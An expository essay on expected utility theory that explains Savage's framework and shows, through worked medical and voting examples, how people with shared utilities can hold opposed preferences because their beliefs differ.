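# Preferences that conflict only because beliefs differ, and the case for expected utility as what meets the real world

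## Utility, belief and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use it, some to predict what people will do and others to judge whether they chose well. The theory separates how much the chooser values each possible outcome from how likely she thinks it is. A preference between two actions depends on both, so two people with the same values can still prefer different actions. For example, two doctors who care equally about a patient and are equally worried about side effects may disagree about prescribing an antibiotic because one thinks the infection is bacterial and the other thinks it is viral.

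### States, outcomes and acts

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) analysed every decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, described fully enough to include everything that bears on the decision. An outcome (Savage's word was "consequence") is what the agent ends up with, and it can be anything she might care about, including money, health, her friends' approval or other people's well-being. An act is an option the agent can choose. Savage described an act entirely by the outcome it yields in each state, so two acts with the same outcomes in every state count as one.

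The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. In the table below, the columns are states, the rows are acts and the cells are outcomes. The numbers are used later.

| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
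| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry and free (utility 10) |

People often do not know what an act would lead to, even in a given state. Savage's solution was to treat this ignorance as further uncertainty about the state, and to describe the states in enough detail that an act and a state together determine the outcome. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg ruins a six-egg omelet, there are four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not ruin the omelet.

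Outcomes and acts are harder to tell apart in life than in a table. Savage imagined someone who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic will be nowhere near water. If owning the suit were an outcome, her ranking of outcomes would change with the news. Savage instead treated buying the suit as an act, and the outcomes as such things as a swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Her ranking of those stays the same wherever the picnic is. Savage made this stability an axiom, which theories of state-dependent utility drop by letting the same outcome have a different value in different states. On Savage's analysis, much of what people ordinarily call their preferences, such as for a job or a tax policy, is preference over acts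 and so already depends on their beliefs.

### What utility ranks and what expected utility ranks

A utility function, written u, assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. A belief, written p, assigns each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If f is an act, f(s) is the outcome it yields in state s, and the expected utility of the act is

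EU(f) = Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))

To calculate an act's expected utility, we multiply the probability of each state by the utility of what the act would yield in that state, then add up the results. For the walker, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

Utility ranks outcomes, and expected utility ranks acts. The walker's utility function ranks being dry without an umbrella to carry above being dry with one, and both above being wet. It doesn't include the probability of rain, so it favours neither taking nor leaving the umbrella until somebody supplies that probability.

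This form of the formula assumes that the choice does not make any state more or less likely. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives a case where that assumption fails. Someone is deciding whether to live on a boat for a year, and choosing to do so somehow makes the boat more likely to be seaworthy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dealt with such cases by using probabilities conditional on the act. Savage's remedy was to describe states and acts so that the dependence does not arise.

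Calculating expected utility takes more than an order of preference among outcomes. Suppose the walker's utilities were 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered and 2 for wet. The order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the sizes of the gaps between utilities must carry information, or the theory's recommendations would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

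The usual way to measure the gap between two values uses lotteries, and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it with three holidays: Amsterdam, which the traveller likes least, then Bangkok, then Cardiff, which she likes most. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, or 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

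Her preferences don't determine the 0 and the 1, though. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and every comparison of expected utilities comes out the same. The zero and the unit can be chosen freely, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and degrees of different size to measure the same temperatures. More generally, one can replace u by a·u + b for any positive a and any b. "Twice as much utility" therefore means nothing, since moving the zero would change the ratio. Ratios between differences in utility are meaningful because they stay the same. On either scale, Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as it is below Cardiff.

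Two people share a utility function if they put the outcomes in the same order with the same relative gaps, so that changing the zero and unit turns one person's numbers into the other's. These numbers can't be used to compare how intensely the two people feel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one traveller may regard Cardiff as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot, and their preferences could still match throughout.

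### Whose probabilities?

The measurement by lotteries assumed that the traveller knew the chances. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the same assumption in their 1944 theory, in which an agent chooses among lotteries whose prizes have given probabilities. They proved that if her preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions, there is a utility function over prizes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

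Thoma notes that the theorem works on any interpretation of probability, including an agent's own degrees of belief, but that the probabilities must be specified before anyone can apply it. On the natural reading, they are objective chances, the same for everybody. Two people who share a utility function will then compute the same expected utility for every lottery, so they cannot disagree about any choice between lotteries.

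Few decisions outside a casino come with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but they do not determine the probability of a storm on the day she climbs. She has to judge how well the data were collected and whether they apply to that day, and another competent climber might judge differently.

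Savage built his theory for cases of this kind. In it, an act's payoff depends on which state obtains, and the states come without given probabilities. The probabilities are the agent's own, and her choices reveal them. Savage's example is a person holding two eggs, one brown and one white. We ask him to name an egg and promise him a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. With enough such choices over enough events, we can rank all events by how probable he thinks they are.

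We can infer his belief from his choice only if his choice of egg does not depend on the size of the prize and a dollar is worth the same to him whichever egg is good. Savage adopted axioms to guarantee both conditions.

### Savage's theorem

The axioms restrict an agent's preferences over acts, and three of them do most of the work.

- **Completeness:** given any two acts, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
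- **Transitivity:** if she does not prefer a first act to a second, or the second to a third, then she does not prefer the first to the third.
- **The sure-thing principle:** when two acts yield the same outcome in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states.

Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy now without waiting to find out. The remaining axioms include the two about prizes just mentioned, a requirement that the agent is not indifferent to everything, and technical conditions that allow exact numbers.

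Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy all of these conditions, there is a single probability distribution over states, and a utility function over outcomes that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The proof starts only from preferences between acts and derives both belief and utility from them. Her preferences are as if one belief and one utility function had produced them, but whether these describe anything in her mind is a separate dispute. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report that Savage's result is regarded as the most convincing justification of expected utility.

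Expected utility theory still has critics, who have challenged each of its three main axioms. Completeness looks doubtful if preference means a considered judgement. It is hard to say whether two more people learning to read is better or worse than two more people reaching the age of sixty, and many philosophers think that rationality does not require anyone to have a view. The well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C back for A ends up with what she started with and less money.

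The French economist Maurice Allais posed a puzzle for the sure-thing principle, working with given probabilities and the corresponding axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. People choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. They then face the same choice, except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option. Many take the certain $2,400 the first time and the gamble with the $2,500 prize the second time. The change affects only tickets on which both options pay the same, so by the axiom it should not alter anyone's choice, and no utility function fits both choices. Differing beliefs cannot explain the switch, because the tickets fix the probabilities.

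Another complaint is that Savage's theorem requires too much. The agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform. Thoma's example is an act that makes the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

Savage thought the axioms described behaviour only crudely, and valued them mainly as a check on his own choices, in the way one uses logic to catch contradictions among one's beliefs. For decisions spread over time, the ideal they describe also needs a rule for learning, usually Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a prior (the belief held before some evidence arrives), multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state, and rescales the results to add up to one. This moves probability to the states that made the evidence more likely than average. A classical agent has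 a single utility function and a single belief, learns by Bayes' rule, and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

### Two questions

The axioms do not require two classical agents to agree. Savage did not believe that reasonable people with the same tastes and information would act alike, though he considered the idea appealing. He suspected that decisions involve another element besides taste that, like taste, cannot be settled by argument.

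If one act yields a better outcome than another in every state, everyone who ranks the outcomes alike will prefer it, whatever they believe. For example, no walker will carry an umbrella too broken to keep off rain, since leaving it at home is better in either weather. But taking a working umbrella is better only if it rains, so the choice can depend on how likely the walker thinks rain is. This raises the question of when preferences conflict although utilities agree, whether between two people, among the members of a committee, or within one person on two different days.

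Either utility or expected utility could be said to meet the world. An onlooker can see whether the walker takes the umbrella, and this choice between acts reflects her expected utilities. The onlooker cannot observe how she ranks getting wet against carrying an umbrella separately from how likely she thinks rain is. But the outcome of the walk is that she comes home wet or dry, and what that is worth to her no longer depends on the chance she gave to rain.

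## How a shared utility function produces opposed preferences

Ann and Ben have a sick child. They can give an antibiotic now (Drug) or hold off (Wait). The infection is either bacterial or viral, and they don't know which. Both parents care only about the child's health, and they agree on the utility of each outcome, as shown in the table.

| | Bacterial | Viral |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | quick recovery, some side effects (0.8) | side effects for no benefit (0.5) |
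| Wait | the infection gets worse before treatment starts (0.3) | recovery without medicine (0.9) |

Drug is better if the infection is bacterial and Wait is better if it is viral, so the utilities alone don't settle what to do. If p is the probability that the infection is bacterial, the expected utilities are

EU(Drug) = 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.3p

EU(Wait) = 0.3p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

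The two options have equal expected utility when 0.9p = 0.4, or p = 4/9 (about 0.44). Drug has the higher expected utility when p is above that value, and Wait does when p is below it.

Ann puts the probability p that the infection is bacterial at 0.7. For her, Drug has an expected utility of 0.71 and Wait has 0.48. Ben puts p at 0.2, which gives him 0.56 for Drug and 0.78 for Wait. So Ann wants to give the antibiotic and Ben wants to wait. If Ann adopted Ben's probability and changed nothing else, she would want to wait too. Their conflict is belief-driven, meaning that they share a utility function over outcomes and still have opposed preferences over acts.

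Different beliefs don't always lead to opposed preferences. Parents who put p at 0.5 and 0.99 disagree a great deal about the infection, but both would give the drug because both probabilities are above 4/9. Parents at 0.44 and 0.45 would choose differently even though they nearly agree about the infection. Their disagreement matters little, though, because neither expects the child to lose more than 0.005 if they give in to the other, compared with 0.23 for Ann and 0.22 for Ben.

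### The treatment threshold

Doctors call the switching point a treatment threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard formula for it:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. For Ann and Ben's child, B is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and H is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the threshold is again 4/9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, not on either parent's belief. Ann and Ben have the same threshold because they have the same utilities, but their different beliefs put them on opposite sides of it.

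The formula works only if the utilities stay fixed when the probability changes. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. The clot then counts twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the utility of the outcome. Ann and Ben avoid the problem because the kind of infection is distinct from how the child fares.

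Two parents of the same child may have such different beliefs because they have different information or different skill in judging it, two possible sources mentioned in *Taking Advantage of Difference in Opinion* (Bradley 2007). Ann may have seen a symptom that Ben missed, or Ben may be better at telling one kind of sore throat from another.

Savage had a simpler case of the same kind, in which two people out walking disagree about which branch of a fork leads home. Both want to get home, so they have no conflict of values, and he suggested that they could toss a coin. He thought that juries were also like this, at least in legal theory, because the law supplies the values through the court's instructions and the jurors differ only about the facts. He saw something similar when a hospital changes its procedures or a panel of experts drafts a report.

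### One person before and after a test

One person can also reverse a preference in this way. Suppose Ann orders the antibiotic on Monday and gets the result of a test for viruses on Tuesday, before the first dose. The test is positive in 84% of viral infections and 9% of bacterial ones, so a positive result is 84/9, or 28/3, times as likely if the infection is viral.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds. On Monday Ann's odds in favour of a virus were 0.3 to 0.7, or 3/7. The result is positive, so she multiplies 3/7 by 28/3 and gets new odds of 4 to 1. Her probability that the infection is bacterial has dropped from 0.7 to 0.2, which was Ben's probability. Her expected utilities are now the same as his were, 0.56 for Drug and 0.78 for Wait, so she cancels the order.

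In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff call this kind of change doxastic preference change, after the Greek word for belief. In one of their examples, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop preferring the toothpaste, even though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever.

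Ann has broken none of Savage's axioms, which apply to the preferences a person has at one time, given her information then. Ann's preferences on Monday all follow from her utility function and a probability of 0.7, so they are complete and transitive and satisfy the sure-thing principle. Her preferences on Tuesday follow from the same utility function and a probability of 0.2, so they satisfy the axioms too. She used Bayes' rule to update her probability between the two days.

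Ann would have violated the sure-thing principle if she had preferred Drug before seeing the test result but Wait after either result. Collins explains in *Subjective expected utility theory* that people who don't revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule can violate the principle in this way. Someone who follows the rule can't, because the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal her current belief. On Monday, Ann's probability of a positive result was 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.315. A positive result would have lowered her probability of a bacterial infection from 0.7 to 0.2, and a negative result would have raised it to about 0.93. The weighted average is 0.315 × 0.2 + 0.685 × 0.93, which is 0.7 again, so the two results could not both have taken her below 4/9.

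The reversal also matches what she would have planned if she had known on Monday that a test result was coming. Her best plan would have been to wait after a positive result and give the drug after a negative one. By her Monday beliefs, this plan has an expected utility of 0.779, compared with 0.71 for giving the drug whatever the result. In Richard Jeffrey's similar model of preference change, a person who learns something adopts the preferences she already had on the supposition that it was true, and the value she places on each fully described possibility never changes.

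Ben would want the test as well. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed that a test is worth doing only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Outside that range, the doctor should treat or withhold treatment without testing. If Ann and Ben's test is free and safe, the thresholds are about 0.12 and 0.88, because the result can change what a parent should do only between those values. The parents' probabilities, 0.2 and 0.7, are both in this range, so they can agree to test first while disagreeing about what to do without a test.

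An observer who records only Ann's acts would see her choose Drug over Wait on Monday and Wait over Drug on Tuesday, even though each option still led to the same outcome in each state. If he assumes that a consistent person has one fixed ranking of acts, he will conclude that Ann is inconsistent. He might also conclude that she had come to care more about side effects. He would need to know about the test result to see that only her belief about the infection had changed.

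New information may not explain every reversal of preference. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker came close to claiming that it does when they argued in 1977 that fixed preferences could account for addiction, habits, fashion and the effects of advertising. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that such explanations cover every case. They point out that how people eat varies with their blood sugar and that many habits change with age. A hungry person does not seem to have learned anything about the world. They call a change in the evaluations themselves valuational, as when a person tires of her usual mustard and starts to like another brand better.

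### A group that votes

With three people and three options, a group can look inconsistent even when none of its members change their minds. Suppose a board of three directors, Dee, Eli and Fay, must choose among options A, B and C. Option A succeeds only in state a, B only in state b, and C only in state c. Exactly one of the three states obtains. The directors care only about success, and they all assign it a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. So each director's expected utility for an option is the probability he or she gives to the state in which it succeeds.

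| | State a | State b | State c | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A, B, C |
| Eli | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B, C, A |
| Fay | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | C, A, B |

If the board votes between A and B, Dee and Fay vote for A, which wins by two to one. Between B and C, Dee and Eli vote for B. Between C and A, Eli and Fay vote for C. So the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

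The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles in the eighteenth century. The usual examples involve voters who want different things. These directors all want the same thing, so their cycle comes entirely from their different beliefs. If they also had the same beliefs, they would rank the options identically.

The board's ranking is inconsistent. It isn't transitive, so no single belief could produce it. A classical agent who wanted only success and preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have to think a more likely than b, b more likely than c, and c more likely than a, which is impossible. Each director has one belief and one utility function, and votes as they imply. Dee and Eli disagree about the states, but neither holds conflicting opinions. Saying that the board prefers A to B means only that A would win a vote between them, and the results of such votes need not be consistent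 with each other as one person's preferences are.

Like a person whose preferences aren't transitive, the board can end up where it started but worse off. Suppose it has settled on B, and any change of plan causes a delay that all three directors count as a loss of 0.05. Someone proposes A. Dee thinks the change raises the chance of success by 0.2 and Fay thinks the increase is 0.1, so both vote for it despite the delay. Someone then proposes C, which beats A by the same margins, and then B, which beats C. After three votes the board is back at B and has lost 0.15 by every director's count.

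Other procedures avoid the cycle. If any director could veto a change, the board would keep whatever option it started with, since none of the three changes has unanimous support. If the directors averaged their beliefs, each state would get a probability of one third and the board would be indifferent among the options.

### When beliefs, utilities or both differ

Ann and Ben, the walkers at the fork and the three directors differ only in their beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, think that much disagreement in society is of this kind. "Everyone wants peace and prosperity", they write, but people have very different views about how to get them. They give no data for this observation. It may be hard to check, because people who say they want both may weigh peace against prosperity quite differently.

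Suppose that the child's grandmother agrees with Ann that the probability of a bacterial infection is 0.7, but minds side effects much more. She rates both outcomes of Drug 0.3 lower than Ann does, and rates the outcomes of Wait the same. For her, Drug has an expected utility of 0.41 and Wait has 0.48, so she would wait, and she disagrees with Ann only because their utilities differ.

Patients differ in this way too. After a blood clot in a deep vein, a patient usually takes anticoagulants for three to six months and then decides whether to continue. They prevent further clots but can cause bleeding. Suppose they prevent 80% of clots and cause serious bleeding in 4% of patients. By Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula for such cases, a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as another clot should continue if her risk of a clot without treatment is above 0.04/0.8, or 5%. For a patient who thinks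 a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 10%. If both accept that their risk is 7%, the first should continue and the second should stop.

Savage remarked that one could treat conflicts of interest as differences of taste, since you and I have different tastes for taking a dollar from me and giving it to you. So to share a utility function, two people must agree about who should have the money. It isn't enough for each to want to be rich. Ann and Ben meet this condition because they care only about the same child.

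The philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar distinction in ethics, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument, he held that science can normally settle disagreements in belief, but that people who agree perfectly about the facts may still be in conflict. The grandmother and Ann are an example, though evidence could still bring them to the same choice. The grandmother's threshold is 7/9, or about 0.78, and Ann's is 4/9, so if they share a belief, they will choose differently only when it lies between those numbers. A test that moved both their beliefs to 0.9 would end the argument about the antibiotic, but they would still disagree about how bad the side effects are.

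When both beliefs and utilities differ, changing only one of them may not resolve the disagreement. Suppose the grandmother has Ben's probability of 0.2 as well as her own dislike of side effects. If Ann persuaded her that the probability is 0.7, she would still want to wait, because 0.7 is below her threshold. The same would be true if Ann instead persuaded her to worry only as much about side effects as Ann does, because 0.2 is below Ann's threshold too.

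The two differences can also cancel out, so that people agree. Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who are considering a duel to the death. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing. A gentleman who thinks he will win with probability q has an expected utility of q − 5(1 − q) from the duel, which is more than 0 only if q is above 5/6. If each is 85% sure that he will win, both prefer to fight. They can't both be right about their chances, and if they shared a belief, at least one of them would back out. Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity, a phrase from the economist Philippe Mongin, because the agreement depends on the two men having different beliefs about who will win.

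## The view that only expected utility meets the world

The two gentlemen prefer to fight although they disagree about who will win, and Ann and Ben want to do opposite things although they agree about how good each outcome would be. In both cases, we can work out what people will choose from the expected utilities of their options, but not from their utilities or beliefs alone. On one view, an agent's values connect to the world only through expected utility, which combines them with the agent's beliefs. The main arguments for this view come from the work of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, and many decision theorists now hold some version of it.

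### Choosing between acts

The simplest argument is that people choose acts, never outcomes themselves. Ann would choose a quick recovery for her child if she could, but she can only give the drug or hold off, and either may turn out well or badly. Her utilities affect what she does only when weighted by how likely she believes each outcome is.

People with the same utilities can therefore act differently, as Ann and Ben do, or act alike despite having different ones. The grandmother and Ben both wait, she because she dreads side effects and he because he thinks the infection is probably viral, and a neighbour watching them would see no difference.

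A choice made without uncertainty, such as picking one of two jars of mustard from one's own shelf, might seem to reveal utility alone. In Savage's terms, this is a choice between constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, so the expected utility of each act is the utility of its outcome, whatever the agent believes. Defenders of the view can treat this as a special case and add, with Thoma, that we are always somewhat uncertain about the consequences of what we do. The mustard may have gone off, for example. Still, choices made under near certainty show how someone ranks outcomes while depending very little on her beliefs. The argument is strongest for decisions like Ann's, where both options are gambles.

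### Recovering belief and utility from preferences

One choice between Drug and Wait reveals little about Ben's belief or his utilities, but a large enough pattern of choices reveals both. Ramsey described how to infer them from choices in 1926, nearly thirty years before Savage did.

He began with an event that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. Suppose Ben prefers a quick recovery to a slow one, and we offer him two gambles. One gives him the quick recovery on heads and the slow one on tails, and the other does the reverse. If he is indifferent between them, he must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use the coin to construct a scale for Ben's utilities, in place of the lotteries we used for the traveller's holidays.

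Once we have the scale, we can use it to measure Ben's other beliefs. Drug has a utility of 0.8 if the infection is bacterial and 0.5 if it is viral. Suppose Ben is indifferent between Drug and a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 0.56. That is a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 0.8, so his probability of a bacterial infection is 0.2. Ann, whose probability is 0.7, would be indifferent only if the guaranteed outcome had a utility of 0.71.

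Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that we should read Ramsey's result as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief, and that in many ways nobody has improved on it. He distinguishes this problem from that of justifying claims about what rational belief is like. Ramsey left some details of the theory unfinished because he thought completing them would be like working out to seven decimal places a result valid only to two.

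Results like Ramsey's and Savage's, known as representation theorems, encouraged a reading of utility that Thoma calls constructivist. On this reading, Ann's probability of 0.7 and her utility of 0.8 for a quick recovery are a convenient summary of how she ranks acts and don't exist apart from that ranking. Savage presented his theory this way. Realists think instead that belief and utility are both psychological, and that utility is something such as the strength of a desire. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott distinguishes the two views by the direction of explanation. Realists hold that Ann prefers Drug partly because she is fairly confident that the infection is bacterial, while constructivists hold that we assign her that confidence because of her preferences.

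The constructivist reading is attractive in practice because we do not need to observe how sure Ann feels, trust her reports of it, or ask how good an outcome is in itself. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, treats utilities as representing the trade-offs between probabilities that a person will accept, and not necessarily how good she thinks each outcome is.

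Using these theorems to argue that *only* expected utility meets the world creates some tension. If we can recover Ben's utilities separately from his belief by looking at his pattern of choices, then his utilities have had a detectable effect on his conduct. A constructivist would answer that what we detected is a feature of his ranking of acts, and that we found it nowhere else. This answer depends on his ranking being rich enough. Thoma points out that in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which does without Savage's constant acts, preferences do not determine a unique probability function.

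### Dutch books and money pumps

An agent also gains or loses by the results of its acts. Whether Ann's child gets better depends on the infection and on whether Ann gives the drug. How much she values a recovery affects the child only through that choice. Two well-known arguments that an agent's beliefs and preferences must fit together rely on this fact.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the child's uncle gives a bacterial infection a probability of 0.7 and a viral one a probability of 0.5, which add up to more than one. A bookmaker sells him a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the infection is bacterial, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it is viral. He considers both prices fair, but he has paid $1.20 and will get back exactly $1. If his probabilities had added up to less than one, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from him instead.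 Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

A money pump exploits circular preferences, like those that led the board through three votes and back to option B at a loss. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* calls such behaviour a dominated strategy, because another strategy, such as keeping what one had, would have done strictly better.

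Critics of Dutch book arguments reply that no bookmaker knows our degrees of belief or can make us bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, accepts this and reads the arguments in a way that does not require anyone to lose money. Someone who is two-thirds confident of something should, other things being equal, regard a bet on it at two to one as fair. If her beliefs make each of several bets fair, and the bets together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with her beliefs. We can discover this without knowing anything about the infection. Christensen concludes that the fault is internal to her beliefs, not a failure to match the world.

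A Dutch book is limited in what it can prove about Ann and Ben, because no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either of them alone. Each person's probabilities add up to one. Every bet Ann accepts has an expected gain of at least zero by her own probabilities, which would be impossible if she were going to lose in both states. The same is true of Ben.

However, a bookmaker can exploit the two of them together. The bookmaker sells Ann a ticket for 69 cents that pays $1 if the infection is bacterial, and sells Ben one for 79 cents that pays $1 if it is viral. Each thinks the ticket is worth a cent more than it costs. The bookmaker collects $1.48 and pays out $1. If the parents share their money, they are certain to lose 48 cents, although neither is open to a Dutch book alone.

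### Which expectation, and whose?

The claim that expected utility meets the world can refer to any of three quantities. The first is expected utility calculated from the agent's own beliefs, which guides her choice. The second is expected utility calculated from the true chances, which determines how well she will tend to fare. The third is the utility she actually ends up with, which strictly speaking is not an expectation.

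Suppose 60% of children with these symptoms and this history have a bacterial infection. If we use that as the true chance, the figures for Ann and Ben's child are as follows.

| | Expected, by Ann's belief (0.7) | Expected, by Ben's belief (0.2) | Expected, by the true chance (0.6) | Realised if bacterial | Realised if viral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

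Ben waits, believing that waiting is worth 0.78. Parents who wait in such cases will average 0.54, and those who give the drug will average 0.68, so Ben gives up 0.14 by his own utility function. This conclusion doesn't depend on Ann's values or on Ben having reasoned badly from his belief. Ann is slightly too optimistic about the drug, but her error loses her no utility because 0.6 and 0.7 are on the same side of the threshold.

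Ben may still do better than Ann. In 40% of these children the infection is viral, and a parent who waited ends up with a utility of 0.9, while one who gave the drug ends up with 0.5. Realised utility can differ from the true expectation even when the agent knows the chances exactly. A reader of the LessWrong post described a game in which a player bets $1 at even money that a die will not land on 1. After each win he must either stake everything he has or leave for good. If his utility is proportional to his money, each further bet multiplies his expected utility by 5/3, so a plan to bet twenty times turns $1 into an expected $27,000 or so. About 97% of the players who follow that plan will leave with nothing.

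The representation theorems and the argument that people choose acts support only the claim about the agent's own belief. To predict that Ben will wait, we have to use his 0.2, because the true chance of 0.6 would lead us to predict that he gives the drug. The formula for expected utility does not settle which probabilities to use. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, sets up the theory with some probability function that ought to guide the agent and deliberately leaves open which one.

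A parent gains or loses the realised utility, and over many similar decisions the average will tend towards the expectation under the true chances. (In a market, traders whose beliefs are far from those chances may lose their money to others.) Dutch books and money pumps also involve real losses, but they are a separate case because they rely on a loss in every state, so the true chances don't affect the result. They can count against the uncle but not against Ben, even though Ben is the one giving up 0.14 in a decision that matters.

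Thoma reports an argument by Richard Pettigrew that starts from realised utility and tries to justify the use of expected utility. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, she would like to choose by how much utility each option will actually yield. She can't know this in advance, so she should use her best estimate. De Finetti's results show that if her estimates are not expectations under a single belief, other estimates would be more accurate whatever happens.

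Suppose an undecided aunt takes Ann's estimate of 0.71 for Drug and Ben's estimate of 0.78 for Wait. We can measure her error by squaring the difference between each estimate and the true utility, then adding the two squares. If the infection is bacterial, the true utilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and her error is 0.24. If it is viral, they are 0.5 and 0.9, and her error is 0.06. Estimates of 0.59 and 0.72 would have been more accurate in both cases, with errors of 0.22 and 0.04. Someone who gave a bacterial infection a probability of 0.3 would calculate those estimates.

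However, no pair of estimates beats Ann's in both states, and the same is true of Ben's. So the argument gives the aunt a reason to calculate with a single belief, but no reason to prefer Ann's to Ben's. It supports choosing by expected utility under one's own belief, as the Dutch book argument does, and it assumes that the agent's aim is realised utility.

The LessWrong post makes a similar observation, although it defends expected utility. A parent with one old car and two children can give the car to the younger child or let a coin decide. She can't also make each child's 50% chance a fact about the world, because that probability describes what she knew. People aim for outcomes, and they use expected utility to choose between acts when they don't know what each act will lead to.

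### Preferences as evidence of belief

So far, the view is best supported as a claim about conduct. Even there, others reject the constructivists' further claim that beliefs and utilities are nothing more than preferences over acts.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, quotes two versions of this claim. Ramsey proposed to define a person's degree of belief as the fraction by which that person multiplies goods and bads in calculations. Patrick Maher wrote in 1993 that probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On Maher's account, if a person's preferences all maximise expected utility for some belief and some utility function, these are her belief and her utility function.

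Christensen objects that beliefs explain many things besides choices. Someone is sad because she thinks she is unlikely to get a job. A character in a film grows more frightened as he becomes surer that a stranger is in his house. An athlete performs badly because he doesn't expect to succeed. Drug trials have to control for the placebo effect because patients who are confident that they are taking an effective medicine tend to improve, and their preferences and choices don't explain the improvement. Ann's probability of 0.7 would help to explain why she lies awake on Monday night as well as why she ordered the antibiotic.

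Ramsey doubted that anyone could measure beliefs by the intensity of a feeling, and said that in any case what mattered was belief as a basis of action. Christensen replies that the opinions we act on are the same ones involved in our emotional lives. The man who is afraid of an intruder would also bet that there is one. If his belief were only a disposition to bet, its regular connection with fear would be a mystery. Christensen adds that a person who came to care about less and less, until he had no preferences at all, wouldn't seem to lose all his opinions about the world.

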